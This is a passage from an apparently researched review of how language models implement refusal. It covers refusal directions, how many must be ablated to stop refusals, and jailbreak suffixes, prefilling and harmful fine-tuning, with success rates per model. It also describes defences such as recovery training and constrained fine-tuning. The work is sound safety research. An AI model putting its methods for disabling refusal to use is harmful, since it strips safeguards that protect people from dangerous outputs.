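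Other studies disagree about how much of the harm signal an attack removes. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce how harmful a prompt appears in the model's activations. But Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which suffixes barely changed the representation of harmfulness, and they don't explain how to reconcile this with their own result on the refusal direction. Perhaps harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, and suffixes mostly suppress the refusal signal. The measured effect also depends on the token position, since a suffix can change the activations a great deal at the template tokens but not at all at the request's own tokens.

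This also helps explain how a jailbroken model can still answer the request. Information about the request can be lost at the template tokens, where the model determines how to begin its reply, but the reply's tokens can still attend to the request directly and retrieve its subject matter.

### A narrow route into refusal

These experiments support the second step of the argument from transfer, that different requests share a mechanism which suffixes disrupt, much better than success rates could. On Gemma 2, different requests depend on the same few template tokens, and suffixes that take over those tokens tend to work on more requests. The experiments don't establish the third step, that the mechanism has few dimensions, because even a few tokens have many dimensions. Gemma 2 2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers in each of its 26 layers, and its template has five tokens after the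 user's message. Patching those five tokens in every layer replaces about 300,000 numbers, any of which might matter for refusal.

A model could have a complicated refusal mechanism that receives information about the request through one narrow route. For example, it might have fifty separate checks, each for a different kind of harm, that all depend on what the last template token receives from the request. Suppose a request triggers one check with a strength of 2, and the model refuses if any check exceeds 1. If a suffix reduces that token's attention to the request from 0.8 to 0.2, the check's strength falls in proportion, from 2 to 0.5, and the model complies. The same happens whichever check the request would have triggered, so the suffix works on all fifty kinds of request without containing anything specific to them.

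Measurements of the refusal direction would look familiar in this imaginary model. If the researcher's harmful examples cover the fifty kinds evenly, the direction points equally toward all the checks, and the suffix lowers every request's reading along it by 75%. Yet ablating the direction would subtract only 0.04 from each check, leaving the triggered one at 1.96 and the refusal intact. We would therefore expect a suffix to suppress the refusal direction both in a model with one direction and in a model with fifty checks behind a single entrance. The evidence against the fifty checks comes from the ablations by Arditi and colleagues, which disabled refusal in real models without using suffixes.

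The reverse combination is also possible. If a model's refusal depends on one direction read at every token, information about the request doesn't have to pass through the template tokens, so a suffix could not block that information by taking over those tokens.

Some evidence suggests that the route and the mechanism occupy different parts of real networks. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights from models with refusal training into their counterparts without it, to find which parts transferred refusal. In both pairs of models, refusal transferred mostly with the MLPs and not with attention, and the search for the most useful blocks of layers always picked one in the middle of the network first. Transplanting additional blocks sometimes made the model refuse less, so the blocks' effects aren't additive. Attention may mainly deliver the request to the MLPs that produce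 the refusal. If so, a suffix that disrupts this delivery reveals little about how the MLPs produce refusal.

Bottlenecks of this kind also occur without suffixes. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In models with weak safety training, the refusal signal persisted during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the fixed template tokens that mark its end. These tokens get the earlier context through attention. Removing certain attention heads raised the refusal signal at these tokens, and in poorly aligned models it cut attack success to below 10%. The models had evidently processed the harm in the request but failed to pass that information on.

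A finer version of patching could distinguish the narrow route from the small mechanism. In a failed attack, researchers would change only the component of the template-token activations along the refusal direction, setting it to its value from a successful attack, rather than replacing the activations entirely. If this made as many failed attacks succeed as the full patch does, one dimension would capture everything about the suffix that matters for refusal. If it worked on only a few, researchers could add directions one at a time and count how many are needed to match the full patch.

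## Interventions that count the directions carrying refusal

Researchers can also count the directions behind refusal without using suffixes. They give the model an ordinary harmful request, remove one direction from its activations and check whether it still refuses. If it does, they remove another.

### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues began this line of work by studying 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a candidate direction for each pair of layer and template token after the request, which gives 160 candidates in a model with 32 layers and five such tokens. For each model, they kept the candidate that best turned refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing little else in the model's behaviour.

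They tested each chosen direction r in two ways. Removal, the ablation described earlier, subtracts an activation's projection onto r. Addition adds r itself to the activation.

In the earlier example, where r = (3, 4), removing the component along r takes both the harmful average (5, 5) and the harmless average (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6). The two averages end up equal because r is the whole difference between them. Individual requests can still differ in other directions, so the experiment tests whether the model needs this average difference to refuse. Adding r to the harmless average (2, 1) gives the harmful average (5, 5).

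Removing the refusal direction largely stopped refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

A second test, on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, gave less uniform results. It measured how often models gave harmful answers after removal, with and without their default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message).

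| Model | Harmful answers with system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. Arditi and colleagues found that this difference in wording alone doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two families, and suggest that they respond differently to system prompts in general. Removing one direction disables most of Llama-2's refusals without the system prompt, but few with it. The model's weights alone therefore don't determine how many directions refusal depends on.

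### A toy circuit with three detectors and one output

Even if removing one direction stopped every refusal, the model might still run many separate checks and only combine their results in that direction. Suppose a model has separate detectors for weapons, fraud and hate, each with its own coordinate. A later layer copies the largest of the three values into a fourth coordinate, the output, and the model refuses if the output exceeds 0.5. All four coordinates are 0 for harmless requests, and the harmful examples are split evenly among the three subjects.

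| | Weapons | Fraud | Hate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons request | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fraud request | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average harmful request | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Weapons request after removal of the average direction | 1.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0 |

Because the harmless average is zero, the refusal direction is the average harmful request. Removing it after the output has formed sets the output to 0 for all three kinds of request, so removing one direction is enough to turn off refusal. But the model uses three dimensions to detect harm, and its weapons reading is still 1.33 when it answers the weapons request.

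The three detectors here all act through the same output direction, so removing it stops all three from causing a refusal. With the fifty separate checks imagined earlier, removing one direction left the others able to cause a refusal. The ablations by Arditi and colleagues are therefore evidence of a common output, but not that the model recognises harm in a simple way.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

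*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division between detecting harm and refusing in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2. The paper compares activations at the last token of the request with those at the last template token. Harmful requests that the model wrongly answered lay close to other harmful requests at the first position, but close to the harmless requests it answered at the second. The first position thus seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse.

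The difference between the average activations at the end of harmful and harmless requests gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama-2, its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, so the two are almost perpendicular. Adding either one makes the models refuse harmless requests.

To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao, Huang and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of harm and the refusal direction mostly doesn't.

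The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. "No" is the correct answer about the cake, but it is also a typical word of refusal. If the refusal direction merely favours such words, the answer would stay "No" even if the judgement changed. For a request about a bomb, the same direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which fits this explanation. When a reader objected that answering "No" differs from declining to answer, Zhao, Huang and colleagues replied that the direction may act more shallowly, by bringing out refusal words directly. They also report that harmfulness directions vary with the kind of risk while refusal directions are more consistent, much as in the toy circuit.

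Researchers also need to be careful about where they take the reading. In 71 of the 75 training runs in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the request explained the readings along the harmfulness direction. If harmful and harmless examples tend to end differently, a researcher could mistake that difference for one in harmfulness.

Translation can also separate the two signals. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) translated 385 harmful requests and harmless counterparts into 17 languages. Qwen2.5-7B answered 96% of the harmful requests in Swahili, although a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless Swahili requests using the model's activations. In the toy circuit, this corresponds to a detector responding while the output stays below the threshold. *HARC* (2026) tries to close this gap by training the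 two signals together. In Yoruba and Zulu, the harm signal itself faded in the later layers, so refusal failed at an earlier stage.

### Eleven reasons to refuse

Models also decline harmless requests, for example because information is missing or they lack the necessary ability. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories, some about harm and others about such limits. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

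They then added each direction to the activations of three models and tested them on 100 prompts that the models should refuse and 100 that they should answer. They had chosen the prompts so that each unmodified model refused half of each group. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma refused at least 92% of both groups, but the wording of the refusals varied with the direction. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person led to replies about not being human, while the one from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

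The results at lower strengths are more informative, however, because the directions' effects can differ little when a model refuses nearly everything. At lower strengths, Joad and colleagues found much the same trade-off across directions between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, though the directions from requests unrelated to safety took effect somewhat more gradually.

Removing the directions showed clearer differences between them. On a common pool of prompts that the models had refused, removing any single category's direction reversed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, while removing a direction computed from examples of all 11 categories reversed 81%. The figures were 39% and 70% for Llama 3 8B, and 74% and 87% for Qwen 7B. Removing one mixed direction was therefore enough to stop most refusals, so the paper's title holds for the variety of refusals but not for the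 number of directions that must be removed to stop most of them.

The toy circuit produces the same pattern. Weapons requests alone give the direction (2, 0, 0, 2), and fraud requests alone give (0, 2, 0, 2). Their cosine is 4/8 = 0.5. Adding either direction to a harmless request raises the output to 2, so the model refuses. Removing the weapons direction from a fraud request leaves (−1, 2, 0, 1). The output is then 1, which is still above the threshold, so the model still refuses. Only removing the mixed direction stops both kinds of refusal. Other circuits could also produce this pattern, but the example shows that distinct directions can exist alongside a single output.

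Joad and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. They broke activations down into features and found a core shared by many kinds of refusal, along with a long tail of features specific to only a few kinds. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) supports this by comparing refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. Adding the direction specific to one kind changed the reason the model gave for refusing.

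### Many directions that each work alone

The average difference is only one of the directions that control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others by optimisation. They looked for whole cones of directions, each consisting of every sum

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which b₁ to b_N are perpendicular and no λ is negative. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains (3, 4) but not (3, −4). Every direction in the cone should stop refusal when removed and cause it when added.

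Wollschläger and colleagues found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. The weakest of these directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and did so faster in smaller models.

A model with a five-dimensional refusal cone may stop refusing after only one direction is removed. Suppose a model refuses only when two outputs both exceed 0.5, and every harmful request sets them to (2, 2). Removing either output stops refusal. So does removing a direction between them, such as (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.32, −0.24). This model has a two-dimensional cone, yet it is as easy to disable as a model with one output.

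Perpendicular directions might also be different stages of one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. The same would happen in the toy circuit if someone removed the weapons detector before the output formed. They therefore introduced a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions λ and μ pass it if, at every layer,

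cos(x, λ) is the same with and without removal of μ, and cos(x, μ) is the same with and without removal of λ.

Several refusal directions passed this test, although each new one worked less well than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together worked better, but it took four to outperform removing the ordinary average direction. Suffixes that suppressed one of the directions worked 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction.

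These results are the best evidence that refusal in Gemma 2 2B has several distinct parts, but they are less conclusive about how separate those parts are. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that optimising every direction towards the same target answers may have limited their ability to find fully distinct mechanisms. The targets came from models with the average direction removed or added, so the search may partly have found other ways to reproduce that direction's effect.

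The average direction isn't purely about refusal either. Removing it lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8. Removing the optimised direction lowered it only to 51.4.

### Models that still refuse after one removal

If more than one direction can trigger refusal, removing a single direction should not stop it. Suppose a model refuses when either of two outputs exceeds 0.5. Weapons requests set the outputs to (3, 1) and fraud requests set them to (1, 3), so the average is (2, 2). Removing the average direction leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the model still refuses both because one output is still above 0.5. An intervention would have to disable both outputs to stop the refusals.

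Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, looked for such cases in eight models. They found 16 typical points among the activations for harmful requests, rather than a single average, and subtracted the harmless average from each to get 16 directions. They then searched for the combination of two to seven directions that best disabled refusal. The table shows the share of 159 HarmBench requests that received a harmful answer. The protected Mistral model had extra training against jailbreaks. The optimised direction comes from the method of Wollschläger and colleagues.

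| Model | No removal | Average direction | One optimised direction | Best two | Best set of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 15.1% | 32.1% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 43.4% | 81.1% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-14B | 45.6% | 74.8% | 45.9% | 75.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5% | 88.1% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1% | 78.0% | 76.1% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
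| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 38.9% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B, protected | 0.0% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 16.4% | 25.8% |

Part of the improvement comes from choosing better directions rather than more of them. On Gemma 2 9B, the success rate was 39% with the average direction and 96% with the best set, but a single optimised direction reached 92%. Piras and colleagues selected each combination from at least 128 trials, with no comparable search for the average direction. This explanation is less convincing on Llama-2-7B, where both single directions failed and success rose steadily as the number of directions grew from two to seven.

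Many of the seven directions were moderately or strongly aligned with each other and with the average direction, so they aren't seven separate mechanisms. Piras and colleagues interpret them as different parts of one curved region in activation space.

The absolute numbers also differ between laboratories. Arditi and colleagues measured 22.6% on Llama-2 7B, but Piras and colleagues got zero when they tried to reproduce it. Piras and colleagues' unmodified Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 43% of the requests, compared with 7% in the earlier paper. When Arditi and colleagues left out Llama-2's system prompt, removing one direction had a larger effect (79.9%) than removing seven did in Piras and colleagues' tests with the prompt in place.

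Model size may also matter. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, July 2026) ranked directions by how strongly a classifier's verdict of harmful or harmless varied along them, then removed the top one, three or five from Qwen models, including four Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

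| Model | No removal | One direction | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

The average direction did no better on the two largest models, at 7% and 6%. Removing up to ten random directions from these models changed nothing, so the extra directions have a real effect.

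Whether those directions represent refusal is less certain. On Qwen3 8B, adding the first direction made the model refuse harmless requests. Adding the second made it refuse some of them but soon produced nonsense, and the remaining three had little or no effect. Arditi and colleagues required a direction to work both when removed and when added, and only the first clearly meets that standard.

Qwen3 14B also lost accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Winninger couldn't explain why. The test of the intervention counted only answers that contained harmful information, so some of the model's apparent resistance may be damage to its abilities. The chain of thought may also contribute, since it gives a reasoning model more chances to return to refusing after the intervention. Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model using a single direction, so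 size alone can't explain the difference.

### One-dimensional control and what it leaves out

In October 2026, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, defended the single-direction result with a more exact definition. Let S(k) be the share of responses that change as intended, and remain coherent, when researchers add or remove k directions. The steering dimensionality is the number t for which

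S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) when k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) when k ≥ t.

Both conditions must hold for addition and for removal. If one direction changes 90% of responses and further directions have almost no additional effect, then t = 1. If S rises from 20% with one direction to 60% with two and 90% with three, then levels off, t = 3.

Wang and colleagues tested one, two, three and five directions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough in both models. Three ways of computing that direction worked on Qwen, and two of the three worked on Llama, which is consistent with the finding that each of many directions can be enough on its own. Piras and colleagues had earlier obtained qualitatively similar results on Qwen2.5-3B, where one direction reached 88% and the best set of directions reached 94%.

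When Wang and colleagues instead instructed the models to refuse every request, removing the safety direction did little to stop the refusals. They also computed directions from refusals of harmless questions. Removing even five of these had little effect on Llama and made many of Qwen's answers incoherent. Models can therefore produce much the same refusal by different internal means. When the instruction was to refuse only harmful requests, removing one direction did stop refusals of those requests, so in these two models a safety instruction alone did not create a backup. This is some evidence against the idea that Llama-2's system prompt protects it by acting as a separate instruction to refuse.

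Most of the disagreement arises because the experiments count different things. Wollschläger and colleagues mainly counted directions that can disable refusal on their own, and there are many. Piras and colleagues and Winninger counted how many directions must be removed before refusal stops. That number is close to one in several small models, but higher in Llama-2 with its system prompt and in the larger Qwen3 models. The work on harmfulness and on the 11 categories concerns how many dimensions a model uses to represent what is wrong with a request and how to decline it. That number can be large even when removing one direction stops every refusal.

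The argument that jailbreak transfer shows refusal training to be shallow depends on how many directions must be removed to stop a model from refusing. Whether the number is one or seven matters little, because both are small compared with the thousands of coordinates in a model's activations. A model that kept refusing after dozens of directions were removed, while remaining competent at other tasks, would be a counterexample. Qwen3 14B is the closest so far, but Winninger removed at most five directions, and the model's other abilities suffered.

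### Whether newer models resist removal

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, and refusal training may have changed since. The developer of one removal method had reported that direction-based removal increasingly fails on recent models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, November 2026) tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer open models. The models in four of the pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters: Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.8; Gemma 2 and Gemma 4; OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1; and two releases of Mistral Small. The fifth pair consisted of smaller Qwen models.

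Young applied several direction-based methods and one that doesn't assume a refusal direction, then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each model still refused. After direction-based removal, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point below their predecessors' to 37 points above. With the other method, they ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. Refusal became harder to remove in some model families, but there was no general trend.

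Only the increase from OLMo 2 to Olmo 3.1 under direction-based removal clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. Gemma's increase under the same method came from requests for malicious code and reversed on the public benchmarks. All the comparisons used a fixed search budget and limited how much the edit could change the model's answers to harmless prompts, so they don't measure what a more persistent attacker could do. They also rely on an automatic judge that nobody has checked against human labels on models edited in this way.

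Refusal could be harder to remove without having more dimensions. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale the output of each layer's components, which lets part of a removed direction return and could make these models look more resistant than they are. Researchers have found that later layers in other models can compensate for a removed component. A newer model that compensates more strongly would keep refusing after the same edit, even if its refusal still depended on one direction.

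## Training experiments on how far into a response safety training reaches

A model might apply refusal only when it starts to reply, whether refusal uses one direction or several. Researchers study how far into a reply refusal training has an effect by comparing models token by token before and after training, or by changing the training and testing the result, and Qi and colleagues did both.

Qi and colleagues first tested how much a refusal depends on its opening words. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made the base version of the model start its replies with similar words. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests without a set opening, 16.4% when the reply had to start with "I cannot", and 2.1% when it had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Base models have already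 learned from ordinary text how refusals continue, so training could make a model look safe just by teaching it a few opening words.

### Comparing two models token by token

To check whether real refusal training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues used the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. At each position in a reply, a model gives every possible next token a probability. If P is the distribution of the refusal-trained model and Q that of the base model, then

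D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all tokens x. The result is 0 if the two models agree exactly.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "Sorry" and "Step". At the start of the reply, the refusal-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the base model 0.20 and 0.80. The divergence is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.20) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.80) ≈ 1.58 − 0.04 = 1.54.

After several words of a harmful answer, the refusal-trained model might give 0.25 and 0.75 while the base model still gives 0.20 and 0.80. The divergence is then only about 0.007.

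Qi and colleagues paired each HEx-PHI request with a harmful answer and measured how much the refusal-trained model's next-token predictions diverged from the base model's at every position in that answer. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the refusal-trained model predicts the next token much as the base model would.

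In a prefilled reply, someone other than the model writes the first tokens. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful answer to 42.1% of requests. With 40 tokens prefilled, the rate was 57.0%.

As Qi and colleagues point out, KL divergence measures how much two models' predictions differ, not how safe the models are. Chat models also differ from base models in style and helpfulness. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) examined the tokens that a base Llama 3 model favours more than its chat counterpart does. These were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so some of the divergence late in a reply may be unrelated to refusal.

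### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues then tried to train a model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They wrote 256 recovery examples, each built from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it interrupted the harmful answer after 1 to 100 tokens. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples, mixed with harmless instructions to preserve its other abilities.

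| Test | Harmful answers before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffixes, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffixes, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. But nearly a fifth of the suffix attacks still worked, and Qi and colleagues expect that attackers could adapt to the defence.

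### Protecting the opening during later fine-tuning

If safety depends on a few tokens, it should also be easy to train away. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful questions and answers, its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. After six updates, it gave harmful answers to 87.9% of test requests, up from 1.5%. Recovery training made models only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning.

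Their second method makes the opening tokens resist change. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. The method multiplies the ordinary training signal for that token by

w = 2 / (1 + r^β),

where a larger β gives stronger protection. At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once a token has become ten times as likely as before, w is 2/101, or about 0.02, with the β of 2 that they used for tokens two to five. With the β of 0.1 that they used after the fifth token, w is still 0.89. Training therefore almost stops changing the protected tokens but continues on the rest.

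With this constraint, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised it to 3.2% instead of 23.4%. The constraint also made training on school mathematics problems somewhat less effective. Llama-2 solved 37.4% of such problems after constrained training and 41.7% after ordinary training.

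Protecting the first five tokens during fine-tuning preserved the model's safety, which is good evidence that its safety depends mostly on those tokens. The method protects this shallow safety but doesn't extend it to later tokens. It works only where a provider controls the fine-tuning, since anyone who has the weights can train without the constraint.

### Why ordinary training concentrates on the opening

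One reason refusal training doesn't reach far into a response is that it lacks examples that start to comply and then refuse. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that a model learns little from even a complete refusal beyond its first words. Training pushes up a target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, then 1 − p is 0.98. Once the refusal has begun, the model may give the next word a probability of 0.98, which reduces 1 − p to 0.02.

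Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that after some position, the base model gives every next token in the training replies a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of its predictions there, which determines how much an update can change them, is then smaller than

C · √(2ε),

where C limits how strongly the model's scores depend on its weights. With ε = 0.02, this is 0.2C. They prove that under both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, late predictions then stay close to those of the base model.

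The theorem's assumption is much stronger than the measurements support. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the exact next token rose after the opening, but only to around 0.5, because a refusal can continue in many ways. With ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which is too large to restrict anything. The theorem also limits how far training may move the weights in total, and this alone partly limits how much late predictions can change. The theorem describes a plausible tendency but doesn't establish how much of the observed concentration comes from weak gradients and how much from missing examples.

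Bach and colleagues also blame weak gradients and describe the result as incomplete learning. Their most informative test changes how a model generates text without training it further. At each step, they compared the scores that the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B gave each possible next token, and penalised tokens that the base version favoured in proportion to the gap between the scores. With four tokens of the reply prefilled, which is still early in a reply, the penalty cut harmful answers from 47.5% to 0.2%. The penalty only amplifies differences that training had already produced, so the chat model must have kept some tendency to refuse after the opening, though one too weak to prevail.

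### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Recovery training is based on the assumption that the danger lies in a harmful opening. Lyu and colleagues tested this assumption by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways. The first used ordinary refusals, and the second used refusals that follow a harmful opening, a version of Qi's method. The third used refusals that resume after harmful text, which was inserted at whichever of several points made recovery hardest for the model. The table shows how often each model continued with a harmful answer.

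| Training | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Harmful text inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Harmful text inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from harmful text inside a refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The first row is a control for Qi's result. Training on additional ordinary refusals left the model vulnerable, so the benefit of recovery training comes from practice at turning back, not from the extra refusals. In the same row, the model was about as vulnerable when harmful text interrupted a refusal as when it came first. "A few tokens deep" therefore describes where training changed the model, but it does not mean that a safe opening commits the model to a safe reply.

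The model with the third kind of training also resisted GCG suffixes, which succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. The comparison doesn't control for the extra refusal training, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Recognising harm without acting on it

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tries to deepen safety training by presenting preference-training examples in stages. Averaged over three models, it suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did between tokens 20 and 100. Total suppression across the answer was about three times as strong, so the method seems to have strengthened safety throughout the answer rather than shifted it toward later tokens.

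*ShallowDefend* instead trains a model to write a short assessment and a decision before it replies. The divergence caused by training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Overwriting the decision makes the reply safer or less safe, so safety still depends heavily on that one part of the response. Training also made the reply after the decision somewhat more robust.

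A model may still recognise harm deep into a reply, well past the point where it stops refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through a model's reply, the template tokens that normally mark the start of its turn. Activations at these tokens distinguished harmful from harmless replies much better than activations at the last written token, and the difference became clearer as the reply grew longer.

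*HARC* reports something similar without inserted tokens. With two of the three readable jailbreaks it examined, the harmfulness and refusal signals both returned strongly while Llama-3.1-8B was writing the harmful answer, but the model kept writing. A high reading along a refusal direction is apparently not enough to stop an answer that has already started.

The paper's training method makes the signals along the harmfulness and refusal directions rise together on harmful requests, both at the end of the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the reply. This cut the average success of four jailbreaks to about a fifth on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The method works only through these directions, so training can reach further into a reply without spreading refusal over many dimensions.

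### Where reasoning models decide

In reasoning models, the first tokens are part of the chain of thought, not the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested whether models decide whether to refuse before, during or after this reasoning. The researchers gave 1,946 harmful or borderline requests to four open models, generated five chains of thought per request and sampled five answers from each chain. If a model decided before it started to reason, answers from different chains would vary no more than answers from the same chain. They varied more in all four models, so the reasoning affects the outcome.

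To find where in its chain of thought a model settles on complying or refusing, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 requests per model for which the outcome depended on the chain. They cut each chain after successive sentences and had the model rewrite the rest ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, where 1 is full compliance. The same sentences had similar effects on another model trained to imitate the same larger model.

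In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome was settled more gradually. On these selected requests, the distilled model's outcome was still settled roughly within the "first few tokens", if that means the start of the reasoning, but GPT-OSS-20B's was not. The two models differ in size as well as training, so we can't be sure that the training caused the difference.

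*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports a late drop in the refusal signal, which also occurs in the distilled Llama, but this conflicts with such an early decision less than it seems to. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured what the model went on to do, while the cliff study applied a classifier to the model's activations. The classifier was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so a high reading during the reasoning may partly reflect the harmful subject rather than a tendency to refuse. The experiment that removed attention heads suggests that the final drop still matters, and cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

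Reasoning can reinforce refusal too. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) also studied the distilled Llama model in *Beyond a Single Direction*. Steering its activations away from refusal reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original chain of thought and 70% when they removed it. When the model wrote a new chain under steering, 94% reversed, and about half of that effect persisted through the new chain after the steering stopped. This suggests that the model stores part of its refusal in text it has already written. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction was less reliable in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models, and that it typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5 to 30%.

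### What token depth explains about transfer

Token depth can explain why suffixes work across requests, regardless of how many directions carry refusal. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with agreement 0.1% of the time, and then gives a harmful answer in 60% of those cases. A suffix that raises the chance of agreement to 90% makes the chance of a harmful answer 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, whatever the request is about, because the same agreeable opening suits them all. If recovery training lowers the chance of a harmful answer after agreement from 60% to 5%, the overall chance falls to 4.5%, even though the suffix still produces the opening.

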